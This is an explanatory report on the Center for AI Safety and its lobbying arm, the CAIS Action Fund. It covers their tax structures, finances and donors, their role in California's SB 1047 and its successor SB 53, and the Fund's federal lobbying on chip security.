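# The CAIS Action Fund and the Center for AI Safety: how research and politics are tied

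## What are the Center for AI Safety and its Action Fund, and how are they connected?

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is a research charity in San Francisco that studies large-scale dangers from artificial intelligence, including human extinction, and tries to draw more researchers into the subject. Its sister organisation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, is a separate nonprofit that lobbies federal and state lawmakers. Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher, is director of CAIS and president of the Action Fund. Both are distinct from CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, despite the similar abbreviation.

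Pairs of this kind are common in American politics. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Sierra Club, for example, each have an affiliated charity. The Center for AI Safety mainly produces research on how capable and how dangerous AI systems are, and the Action Fund asks legislators for laws based on such findings. Critics have therefore asked whether the politics influences the research. The answer depends first on how separate the two organizations are, in law and in practice.

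### The Center

Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang founded the Center in 2022. Hendrycks was finishing a doctorate at Berkeley and was already known for creating benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks researchers use to compare AI systems. One of them, MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, was for some years the usual test for language models. Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety*, a profile drawn from the charity's tax return, dates its formation to April 2022 and lists first-year revenue of $6,660,060, spending of $816,760 and a staff of five.

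Much of the Center's early work was field-building, meaning recruiting and equipping other researchers. In 2022 it ran a workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, that drew more than 140 papers, and a contest to detect hidden backdoors in neural networks that drew over 1,200 entries from 70 teams. It also paid philosophers to work on the conceptual problems of AI safety. Impala's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, another digest of tax filings, also lists a textbook and a series of workshops for legal scholars in 2023. The Center does its own research as well. According to its *Compute Cluster* page, it gives outside researchers free use of 80 A100 GPUs, a type of Nvidia chip, because few researchers outside industry can afford to run large models.

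The public knows the Center mostly for a one-sentence statement it published on 30 May 2023, which said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and several hundred other researchers and executives. The statement proposed no law, agency or timetable, which is largely why people who disagreed about regulation could all sign it. It showed that many leading figures took the risk seriously, but it included no estimate of the risk and no argument that it was real.

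Advocacy was also part of the charity's mission. The Center for AI Safety's donation page, *Help us mitigate AI risks*, repeats the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, and lists advice to governmental bodies among the things that donations pay for. Benevity's *CENTER FOR ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE SAFETY INC*, an entry in a workplace giving directory, includes a mission statement that commits the Center to "advocating for safety standards". More recently, the Center for AI Safety (2026) announced public campaigns aimed at online creators and the music industry. So the Center is not purely scientific, and the boundary between it and the Action Fund comes from tax law.

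### What the two legal forms allow

The Center is a 501(c)(3), named after the paragraph of the US tax code that exempts charities. Its donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. In exchange the charity may not support or oppose any candidate for office, and lobbying may form no "substantial part" of its activities. The code leaves "substantial" undefined. A charity that wants a firm number can opt, under section 501(h), for a sliding scale based on its yearly spending on charitable purposes. It may then put into lobbying:

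- 20 per cent of the first $500,000
- 15 per cent of the next $500,000
- 10 per cent of the next $500,000
- 5 per cent of everything above that, with a ceiling of $1 million in all

A charity may spend at most a quarter of its lobbying allowance on appeals that urge the public to press legislators. A charity spending what the Center spent in 2022 would have had an allowance of about $147,500. It would have needed a budget of roughly $7 million to cover the $501,237 in lobbying fees that the Action Fund reported for 2024. No charity under this test can have an allowance above $1 million.

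These rules define lobbying narrowly, as communications that refer to specific legislation and take a view on it, addressed to legislators and their staff or, with a call to action, to the public. Nonpartisan analysis does not count as lobbying, even when it reaches a conclusion about a bill, as long as it sets out the facts fully enough for readers to judge for themselves and does not directly urge them to contact a legislator. Technical advice that a legislative committee has requested in writing does not count either, nor does most contact with executive agencies about regulations. A charity can therefore publish a great deal of policy research, with recommendations, without using any of its lobbying allowance.

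The Action Fund is a 501(c)(4), so it may lobby without any such limit as long as the lobbying serves its stated purpose. A 501(c)(4) may also take some part in elections if that is not its main activity, but the Action Fund reported no campaign activity in 2024. Its donors get no tax deduction.

Both charities and 501(c)(4)s can keep their donors' names from the public. Charities report their large donors to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which withholds the names from the public copy of their tax returns. Since 2020, 501(c)(4)s have not had to give the IRS these names. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*, an article about a different group, Public First Action, notes that critics call 501(c)(4)s "dark money" vehicles for this reason. Outsiders mostly learn who funds either kind of organization when donors publish their own grants, or when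 the donor is a foundation whose tax return lists them.

A charity and a 501(c)(4) may share a founder, officers, staff and an office. In *Regan v. Taxation With Representation of Washington* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld the limit on charities' lobbying partly because a charity could set up an affiliate to lobby for it. The court understood the IRS to require that the two be separately incorporated and keep records good enough to show that deductible gifts do not pay for lobbying. Lawyers also advise separate bank accounts and board minutes, timesheets for anyone who works for both, and a fair split of the rent. If the charity gives the affiliate money, it has to restrict the grant to charitable uses, or the money can count against the charity's lobbying allowance.

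These rules keep the Treasury from subsidising lobbyists, but they allow the same people to run the research and set the political strategy. A pair of organisations could keep perfect timesheets while one person made every decision at both.

### The Action Fund on its tax returns

The Action Fund was formed in July 2023, two months after the extinction statement, according to its first tax return as reproduced by Intellispect. InfluenceWatch's *Center for AI Safety (CAIS)*, a June 2024 profile, describes the two as sister organisations and cites the IRS letter recognising the Action Fund's status in September 2023. That month, the Action Fund hired Varun Krovi to run it. Krovi had been a chief of staff on Capitol Hill and, according to the CAIS Action Fund's *Action Fund Team*, contributed to the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chipmaking.

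It was much larger in its second year than in its first. The 2023 figures below come from Intellispect, and the 2024 figures come from Siviq, which republishes the IRS's electronic filing data.

| | 2023 (from July) | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $718,870 | $3,577,153 |
| Expenses | $139,139 | $2,394,762 |
| Lobbying fees | $0 | $501,237 |
| Legal fees | $16,415 | $476,914 |
| Other outside services | $0 | $765,098 |
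| Pay and benefits | $106,636 | $570,202 |
| Rent and occupancy | $0 | $17,540 |
| Employees | 2 | 4 |
| Net assets at year end | $579,731 | $1,762,122 |

Nearly three quarters of the Action Fund's 2024 spending went to outside firms and contractors. It spent at least $501,237 on lobbying that year. That figure covers only fees to hired lobbyists, and any lobbying by its own staff is counted under pay. The Action Fund also co-sponsored SB 1047, the California bill on the safety of the largest AI models, that year. It finished 2024 with a surplus of $1,182,391, about a third of its revenue.

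Krovi and senior policy counsel Nathan Calvin were the only employees paid more than $100,000. Including benefits, Krovi received $293,975 and Calvin $132,280. By November 2026, the Action Fund's team page listed only Krovi.

In both years the Action Fund listed "AI safety and policy research" among its key programs, beside advocacy, lobbying and events. This complicates the picture of one body doing research and the other lobbying, but probably only slightly. In 2023 the Action Fund had two employees and spent little beyond their pay. It gave no separate figure for research in either year and identified no studies in its returns. The phrase looks like standing text from a mission document.

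The latest available return is for 2024 and is dated 17 November 2025. With the usual extension, the 2025 return was due in mid-November 2026, but public copies appear some time after filing.

### Who governs it, and the "no" about related organisations

Hendrycks was the Action Fund's unpaid president in both years and reportedly worked five hours a week. In 2023 the other officers included Bri Treece, the secretary, who was also unpaid and reportedly worked 15 hours a week. Cause IQ lists Treece as the Center's chief operating officer. Two of the Center's senior people therefore spent a combined 20 hours or so a week on the Action Fund in its first months. If the Center was paying them for those hours, the separation rules would call for some reimbursement or accounting between the two organizations. Any such accounting would be in internal records.

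By the end of 2024 the Action Fund's board had two voting members, and it reported one of them as independent. That member appears to be Hendrycks. The filing lists three people (Hendrycks, Krovi and Calvin), two of them as directors, and the IRS's definition of independence excludes anyone who draws a salary from the organisation, which rules out Krovi and Calvin. The definition is mainly about pay and business dealings with the organisation, so an unpaid founder can meet it.

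The Action Fund also answered "no" when the form asked whether it was related to any other organisation. For nonprofits, "related" here refers to control, so the answer does not rule out other connections with the Center. Two nonprofits are related if one can appoint or remove a majority of the other's board, if a majority of one's directors are directors, officers, employees or agents of the other, or if the same people control both. A shared founder, name, website or address does not make them related.

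On that test the answer may well be correct. Hendrycks held one of two board seats, which is not a majority. The Action Fund also reported that nobody outside its board could elect directors or approve the board's decisions. If the second director held no post at the Center and there was no other form of control, "no" would be the right answer even for two organisations that work closely together every day, so it is poor evidence of distance between them.

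The answer affects what outsiders can see. If the Action Fund had answered "yes", it would have had to attach a schedule naming the Center and reporting larger dealings between them, such as grants, reimbursements and shared staff or premises. It would also have had to report Hendrycks's hours and pay at the Center, which the return now lists as zero. Hendrycks might not have counted as independent, because salary from a related organisation also disqualifies a director. The Center paid Hendrycks $119,465 in 2022. If it was still paying a salary in 2024, a "yes" would have left the board with no independent members.

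For 2023, the Action Fund also reported $0 in contributions from related organisations. This doesn't rule out a gift from the Center, because if the Action Fund did not regard the Center as related, it would have entered the gift on the next line, with all other contributions. According to its returns, the Action Fund made no grants to anyone, including the Center, in either year.

Some other entries in the 2024 return are odd enough that no single ticked box should be given much weight. The Action Fund reported that its audited accounts were consolidated, meaning that they combined two or more organisations. If the other was the Center, the auditors treated the two as one unit even though the tax return treats them as unrelated, which is possible because accountants use a different test. But the audited totals on the return equal the Action Fund's own revenue and expenses plus $98,798 in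 donated services and facilities, so it seems more likely that the accounts cover the Action Fund alone and the box was ticked in error. The Action Fund also reported that no contractor received more than $100,000, which would mean that its $501,237 in lobbying fees went to at least six firms.

The $98,798 is the closest the filing comes to evidence of shared resources. It could be free office space or staff time from the Center, or pro bono work by a law firm, but the return does not identify the giver. The two organizations have shared premises. Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund* lists the same floor of 505 Montgomery Street as its profile of the Center, and both organizations later moved to the same suite at number 555. The Action Fund reported no rent in 2023 and $17,540 in 2024.

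### Who pays for them

The best-documented link between the two is a donor, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a long-standing funder of work on AI risk. He gives partly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which convenes panels of evaluators to recommend grants and publishes the results. For 2023, SFF (2023) listed an early grant of $600,000 to the Action Fund. If it arrived that year, it made up 83 per cent of the new organisation's revenue. The later amounts come from SFF's *Initiative Committee* page, which lists grants that Tallinn's advisers proposed themselves, and from its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) and *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

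| Money from Jaan Tallinn | Action Fund | Center |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 round | $600,000 | $893,000 |
| 2024, Initiative Committee | $1,000,000 | $1,300,000 |
| 2024 round | $1,621,000 | $1,146,000 |
| 2025 round | $772,000 | $289,000 |

The figures for the rounds are mostly recommendations, and some may never have been paid. The Center's 2025 figure is too low, because an early grant of $433,911 had already exceeded it. Even so, Tallinn's money is split roughly equally between the Center and the Action Fund, and since 2024 the evaluators have favoured the Action Fund. If the 2024 sums do not overlap and all arrived within the year, they make up about 74 per cent of the Action Fund's contributions. The other donors' names are not public.

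The Center has had a broader funding base, though it too relied on one source for its first two years. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety* (2022) records a grant of $5,160,000 in November 2022. Good Ventures, the foundation through which Open Philanthropy's main backers give, supplied another $4,025,729, by Cause IQ's count. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety Exit Grant* (2023) records a parting grant of $1,866,559, enough for about a year. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc* counts $13.0 million from nine institutions in filings for 2023 and 2024. The second largest, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation at $2.5 million, gives largely on the advice of individual clients, so the list doesn't name some of the real donors.

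One grant in Tallinn's 2024 list gave the Center $300,000 for research and analysis relevant to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that controls exports of advanced chips. The CAIS Action Fund, the Center's sister organisation, was asking for new rules in the same field. Its policy priorities include compute security, which means knowing where such chips are and keeping them from unauthorised users. A charity may do this research, since analysis for an agency is not ordinarily lobbying. But the Initiative Committee takes no applications and approaches organisations with its own ideas, so the idea for this research probably came from the funder's side.

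## What was SB 1047, and what did the Action Fund do for it?

SB 1047 was a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophes, such as biological attacks or cyberattacks on power grids. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill. Both houses of the legislature passed it by wide margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. The Action Fund was about seven months old when Wiener introduced the bill, and backed it from that day.

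### The three co-sponsors

In California, a bill's sponsor is usually an outside group that wants the law. The legislator who introduces the bill, called the sponsor in Congress, is called its author. A sponsor may bring the idea or a first draft. It then supplies witnesses, recruits other supporters, lobbies members and helps the author decide which amendments to accept. Sponsors have no vote, and the author makes the final decisions. The role is public because committee staff name the sponsors in their written analysis of each bill.

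SB 1047 had three co-sponsors with somewhat different aims. The Action Fund was concerned with catastrophic risk. Encode Justice, a youth organisation founded by Sneha Revanur, campaigned on AI more broadly. Economic Security California Action, a progressive group that works on economic power, wanted a publicly owned computing cluster. The group's launch announcement, *Landmark CA legislation would create ‘public cloud’ allowing equitable AI access* (2024), led with the cluster and gave safety testing much less space. According to Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 our side of the story*, a blog post that draws on anonymous sources among the supporters, the cluster was Economic Security's idea, and some kind of deal joined it to the safety provisions.

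It is harder to establish what the Action Fund wrote. Legislative papers record each amendment but not who drafted it. The blogger, an admirer of Hendrycks, could only "imagine" that the Center had supplied technical expertise. One small clue is that Assembly staff attributed their explanation of an exemption in the bill to "the author and sponsors", so the sponsors were still explaining the drafting as late as June. The original idea seems to have come at least partly from Wiener, who attended discussion evenings about AI in San Francisco in 2023. The Action Fund probably shaped the technical definitions, but that is an inference from its expertise.

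The same blog post, written by a well-informed sympathiser, lists the Center itself as a co-sponsor, but the official documents name the Action Fund.

### What the final text required

The duties applied to anyone who trained a "covered model". The version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that reached the governor covered a new model if its training used more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Assembly staff estimated in June 2024 that the compute threshold was roughly ten times what had been used to train any existing model.

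If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $139 million, so SB 1047 would have covered a training run just over the compute threshold. If the price fell below $1.44 an hour, the same run would cost less than $100 million and the bill would not have covered it. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute threshold every year, but the $100 million threshold could only have risen with inflation. As computing got cheaper, the cost threshold would probably have exempted models that met the compute threshold.

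Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data. A company that fine-tuned a covered model took on the duties of a developer if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. On the chip above, that much compute costs about $42 million. If the fine-tuning fell short of either threshold, the original developer was meant to stay responsible. It was also responsible for "covered model derivatives", meaning copies and modified versions. But the definition of a derivative mentioned fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Under a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for $10,000 was neither a covered model nor a derivative. This looks like a side effect of a late amendment. The original developer still had to test what such modifications could do to the model.

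The bill aimed at "critical harm", which it defined as any of these:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- the same scale of harm from a model that acts with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a serious enough crime if a person did it
- other harms of comparable gravity

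A model had to cause the harm or "materially enable" it. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

Before training began, a developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers. It had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping training and every copy of the model under its control. It also had to adopt a written safety and security protocol. The protocol had to set out the tests for critical harm, the safeguards, and the conditions that would trigger a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer had to publish a redacted version, and the attorney general could demand the full text.

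Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model, or use it internally for anything except training, evaluation and legal compliance. The general standard was "reasonable care", the test used in negligence law. A court could compare the developer's protocol with those of its competitors when judging whether it had met that standard.

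From 2026, the bill would also have required developers to get an independent audit every year and publish a redacted report of it. A senior executive would have had to sign an annual statement of compliance. Developers would have had 72 hours to tell the attorney general about any safety incident that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, such as the theft of a model's weights (its trained parameters) or a model acting without a user's request. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough compute to train a covered model, and be able to shut down what those customers were running.

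The whistleblower section was broader than the rest. It protected employees, contractors and unpaid safety advisers who reported a breach to the attorney general or the labour commissioner. It also protected them if they reported an unreasonable risk from a model too small for the other rules to cover, even if their employer had broken no law.

The bill gave the attorney general the power to enforce it, including by asking a court to order a developer to comply. The large fines applied only if a violation had caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A first violation could bring a fine of up to 10 per cent of the price of the compute used in training, and a later one up to 30 per cent. For the $139 million run above, the maximum fines would be about $14 million and $42 million. Courts could also award damages.

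A nine-member Board of Frontier Models would have approved the state's regulations. Its seats included one for the open-source community, one for the AI industry and one for a specialist in AI safety, and nobody with a financial stake in a regulated company could serve. Economic Security's cluster, by now called CalCompute, had been reduced to a plan for a public cloud, preferably at the University of California. A consortium of 14 would design it, but only if the legislature provided the money.

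### From introduction to the governor's desk

Senator Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. In his office's announcement, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development*, Nathan Calvin of the Action Fund argued that the state should spread the industry's best safety practices while keeping AI open to academics and startups. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had both signed the Center's extinction statement, endorsed the bill the same day.

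The March draft, analyzed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), was stricter. It had no cost threshold. Before training a model, a developer would have had to decide whether it could reasonably rule out that the model would be dangerous, and certify the answer to a new Frontier Model Division under penalty of perjury. A developer that could not rule out the danger would have had to adopt safeguards, and could not have started training while an unreasonable risk remained. The draft also covered models below the compute threshold if they could be expected to match larger ones on common benchmarks. That clause would have given legal weight to the kind of test the Center produces. The clause was gone by June, and nothing shows that the Action Fund wrote it.

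The Senate passed the bill 32–1 on 21 May. By the time it reached the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in June, it applied only to models that cost more than $100 million. The committee rewrote much of the rest, and its staff explained why in the committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024).

The bill originally exempted developers who could show that a model was harmless, but they had to do so before training it, when there was no model to test. The California Chamber of Commerce, which led the trade associations against the bill, called this a "perpetual catch-22". The committee agreed and removed the exemption, which made the bill tougher because every covered developer now had to follow the rules.

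The committee did more for open-source developers. It limited the shutdown duty to copies that a developer controls, so nobody would have had to build a remote off-switch into a model that others could download. Other changes made the bill stricter. The committee closed a loophole that would have let a company copy its own model to new hardware and claim an exemption for the copy. It replaced a duty to "refrain" from releasing dangerous models with a plain prohibition. It also made outside audits compulsory and, from 2028, required a certificate before release.

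In its letter to the committee, the Action Fund warned that without a law, the safety of California's citizens "could be imperiled". It also argued that the bill would help academics and startups compete. Most of the 39 registered supporters were AI safety groups and small technology companies, though they included the state council of the Service Employees International Union. The 19 outright opponents were nearly all business associations. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, offered to support the bill if it were amended.

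The last big changes to the bill came in August, and the AI company Anthropic won many of them. Wiener dropped the perjury clause and the Frontier Model Division. Developers now had to take "reasonable care" rather than provide "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe, as in the June text. The amendments added the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning and removed the audit certificate, a rule that companies publish uniform prices, and a power for courts to order the deletion of a model. Rob Eleveld, in *California SB 1047 watchdog or lapdog*, complained that the technology lobby had "severely weakened" the bill. The loss of a dedicated regulator supports that view. But the amendments also brought audits forward from 2028 to 2026 and made companies publish their safety protocols, which the June text had let them file privately with the state.

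Anthropic then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta stayed opposed, as did the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House. Elon Musk gave what Pluribus News called a tepid endorsement. Astral Codex Ten's author suspects that Hendrycks influenced him, since Hendrycks advised Musk's company xAI on safety. Encode Justice recruited more than a hundred members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA to support the bill. Opponents accused Hendrycks of a conflict of interest over shares in an AI company.

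The Action Fund's tax return does not separate its lobbying in Sacramento from its lobbying in Washington, so the cost of its campaign for SB 1047 is unclear. Calvin did its most visible work, speaking for it at each stage and telling the press in August that "the vast majority of Californians" were in favour. Supporters and opponents had each commissioned polls worded in their favour. Astral Codex Ten reports that when people from the two sides agreed on neutral wording, 62 per cent supported the bill and 25 per cent opposed it.

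The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August, and the Senate approved the amended text the next day. Senator Wiener's office reported the Assembly vote as 49–15 in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and the Senate vote as 29–9 in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, a Wikipedia article copied on Kris Yotam's wiki, gives 48–16 and 30–9. California legislators can change or add votes after a roll call if this doesn't alter the result, so one switched vote in the Assembly and one added vote in the Senate would explain the difference.

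Wiener's release on the Assembly vote quoted Calvin, for the Action Fund, and Hendrycks, as executive director of the Center, although Hendrycks was also president of the Action Fund. He called the vote "a landmark moment for AI safety". A comment like that would not normally count as lobbying by a charity, but it lent the Center's name to a bill the Action Fund backed.

### The veto

Newsom made three objections in his veto message, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) quotes at length. He said the bill applied only to the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security". He also said it did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, and that it was not based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems can do. He accepted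 that the risks were real and that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener called the charge that the bill lacked evidence absurd and complained that the governor's staff had not raised these criticisms while the bill could still be amended. Calvin called the veto a "dangerous gamble" and said the Action Fund remained "committed to advocating fiercely for AI safety in California".

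Supporters of the bill suspected that Newsom had other motives for vetoing it. Astral Codex Ten points to Ron Conway, an investor who had lobbied against the bill and had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall election in 2021. This shows that Conway had access to Newsom and that Newsom had a reason to be grateful, but not that Conway changed his mind. The post's sources had also just lost the fight over the bill, which may have biased their account.

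### The main objections, and how well the sponsors answered them

The loudest objection concerned open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to download and alter. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in *Fortune* that the bill's "kill switch" would ruin open-source AI. The June amendment had already addressed this by limiting the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control. It did not solve a harder problem, which was that developers cannot recall published weights and other people can cheaply remove the safeguards. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that OpenAI's models begin to change their behaviour after fine-tuning on some 200,000 tokens (fragments of text), compared with an estimated 13 trillion in GPT-4's original training. A company that took the bill seriously might therefore have had to keep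 a very capable model closed. For the sponsors, that was the purpose of the law, because if a terrorist group can adapt a model for an attack, the company that released it is the only party likely to obey a regulator.

The Chamber of Commerce objected mainly to the bill's treatment of liability. It wanted users who intend harm to be held responsible, and it opposed holding developers liable for misuse they could not foresee. The sponsors conceded a good deal on this issue. By August the bill no longer included the threat of perjury, the standard was reasonable care, and the large fines required actual harm or an imminent threat. California negligence law already makes people responsible for injuries they cause through lack of ordinary care, so the principle was not new. The bill added duties that applied before anyone was hurt and a public official to enforce them. The objection that terms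 such as "unreasonable risk" were vague still applied after the amendments, though it also applies to negligence law generally.

Newsom's complaint about size had the most merit. Compute is a rough proxy for danger. The Assembly committee's staff admitted that a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be able to cause critical harm, while many models trained with 10^26 might turn out harmless. The sponsors replied that a high threshold spared startups and that the state could adjust it. That reply is only partly right, because the agency could change the compute threshold but not the $100 million floor, so the bill still would not have covered a dangerous model that was small and cheap to train.

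Astral Codex Ten dismisses the governor's argument as one nobody sincerely holds, since industry had spent the year asking for smaller models to be left alone. A year later, the Chamber and two other trade groups made the same argument against the successor bill. They cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that small developers can build risky models, and said they had taken the same position on SB 1047. They may have been arguing tactically, since a rule covering every developer would have been much harder to pass, but their point about DeepSeek is sound.

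People also disagreed over whether California or the federal government should regulate AI. The Chamber warned of conflicts with federal rules, and many people on both sides would have preferred a national law. Wiener's office answered that Congress was paralysed and that President Biden's executive order on AI might not last. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The bill did not apply where federal law pre-empted it, and state audit rules had to be consistent with guidance from the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI. Newsom largely sided with the sponsors, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted".

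A final criticism, from the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, was that the law would protect the biggest companies from competition. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, so they probably weren't behind it, although a rule can still help large firms that dislike it.

### SB 53, the successor

After the veto, Newsom asked a group led by Li and two other academics and policy experts, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to study how to regulate frontier models. Supporters of SB 1047 distrusted Li, whose startup had funding from Andreessen Horowitz. But the group's report of June 2025 favoured transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent evaluation, all of which SB 1047 had contained in some form. Wiener based SB 53 on the report. Encode told CalMatters, for *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*, that this time the governor's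 staff had helped shape the final amendments before the vote. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

The comparison below draws on the enrolled text of SB 1047 and the Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
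| Harm in view | Mass casualties, or $500 million of damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident |
| Safety plan | Required before training, with reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Large developers publish a plan and must follow it, but largely choose its content |
| Ban on releasing dangerous models | Yes | No |
| Shutdown capability | Yes | No |
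| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and advisers | Employees who work on safety risks |
| Main civil penalty | Up to 10 per cent of training compute cost, then 30 per cent | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Checks on cloud customers | Yes | No |
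| CalCompute | A plan, if funded | A plan, if funded |

SB 53 keeps many of SB 1047's disclosure requirements but drops most of its powers to prevent harm. A company must explain how it manages catastrophic risk and can be fined for breaking its own plan, but no official can object that the plan is too weak. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, but amendments removed them. Anthropic, which had been lukewarm about SB 1047, endorsed SB 53 and contrasted it with the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates."

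Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action and a newer group, the Secure AI Project, sponsored SB 53. The Action Fund was not a sponsor, and neither it nor the Center appears on the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's long list of registered supporters, which does include several of their old allies, such as the research group Redwood Research. Calvin, who had been the Action Fund's main advocate in Sacramento, had moved to Encode by then, and the fierce advocacy in California that he had promised on the Action Fund's behalf went on largely without it. His departure and the Action Fund's growing interest in federal policy may partly explain its absence.

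SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law that takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires incidents to be reported within 72 hours, a deadline that California dropped. The first reports that SB 53 requires from California's state agencies are due on the same date. Agencies must publish anonymised summaries of safety incidents and whistleblower complaints, and the Department of Technology must advise the legislature on whether 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue are still the right thresholds.

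## What has the Action Fund asked for in Washington?

In Washington, the Action Fund has mainly asked for a law against smuggling American AI chips to China. The bill it backs, the Chip Security Act, would make companies check that their most advanced chips stay in the countries they were exported to. It would not regulate how companies train and release AI models, as SB 1047 would have. The Action Fund's stated purpose used to be reducing "societal-scale risks" from AI, but its website now puts American leadership in AI first.

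### What it spends

The Action Fund's registration as a federal lobbyist took effect on 11 September 2023, the same month it hired Krovi. Registered organisations report to Congress every quarter under the Lobbying Disclosure Act. They estimate their lobbying spending to the nearest $10,000 and name the bills they lobbied on and the agencies they lobbied, but they don't have to say which side they took.

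According to secondary tallies, the Action Fund spent about $490,000 on federal lobbying in 2024 and $420,000 in 2025, including payments to outside firms. Both figures may be a little high. An organisation with its own lobbyists must include payments to outside firms in its total, and the firms report the same money as income, so adding up all the reports counts those payments twice. The fourth-quarter reports needed for a full-year 2026 figure are due in January 2027.

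The 2024 tally is close to the $501,237 in lobbying fees on that year's tax return, but the two figures cover different work. The tax return figure covers only hired lobbyists, on both state and federal bills. The reports to Congress also cover the Action Fund's own staff and talks with senior executive officials, but they normally leave out state lobbying. Filers may use the tax code's definition of lobbying instead of the Act's, but must then include state work. If the Action Fund did this in 2024, part of the $490,000 went to the campaign in Sacramento, and the fall in 2025 may reflect only the end of that campaign.

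Either way, the sums are small by Washington standards. The company figures below for 2025 and 2026 come from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), and OpenAI's 2024 figure comes from the Center for AI Policy's *AI's Lobbying Surge and Public Safety*. The Center for AI Policy was also a lobbying group, concerned with catastrophic risk, and the figure for its spending comes from Legis1, a site that tracks lobbying.

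| Organisation | Period | Federal lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| Action Fund | 2024 | about $490,000 |
| Action Fund | 2025 | about $420,000 |
| Center for AI Policy | January–March 2025 | $77,591 |
| OpenAI | 2024 | $1,130,000 |
| OpenAI | April–June 2026 | $1.2 million |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $3.1 million |
| Anthropic | January–June 2026 | over $3.5 million |
| Microsoft | April–June 2026 | $2.69 million |
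| Google | April–June 2026 | $3.57 million |
| Meta | April–June 2026 | $5.99 million |

At its 2026 rate, Meta would spend the Action Fund's 2025 lobbying total in less than a week. The comparison is a bit unfair because the companies' totals cover all their lobbying, including Meta's on child safety and privacy and Anthropic's on military procurement and healthcare.

The Action Fund is fairly large for a group that lobbies on AI safety. The Center for AI Policy used three in-house lobbyists, according to Legis1, and spent roughly half a million dollars in its first year and a half of filings. The American Security Fund, which works on AI safety and biosecurity, paid one outside firm $30,000 in the third quarter of 2025, according to a Senate filing.

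The Action Fund is one of many groups lobbying on AI. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counted 3,570 federal lobbyists who worked on AI in 2025, about 26 per cent of the total (reported in Moore, 2026, *AI Boom on K Street*). Most of them represented companies. Lobbying firms earned more than $53 million from AI work in the first quarter of 2026, 36 per cent more than a year earlier (Oprysko, 2026, *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech*). Even more money goes into elections. Public First Action, another 501(c)(4) that wants stronger oversight of AI, says it has raised $80 million, including $20 million from Anthropic (Axios, 2026, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*). The Action Fund can't match these sums, so any influence it has must come mostly from expertise, contacts and allies.

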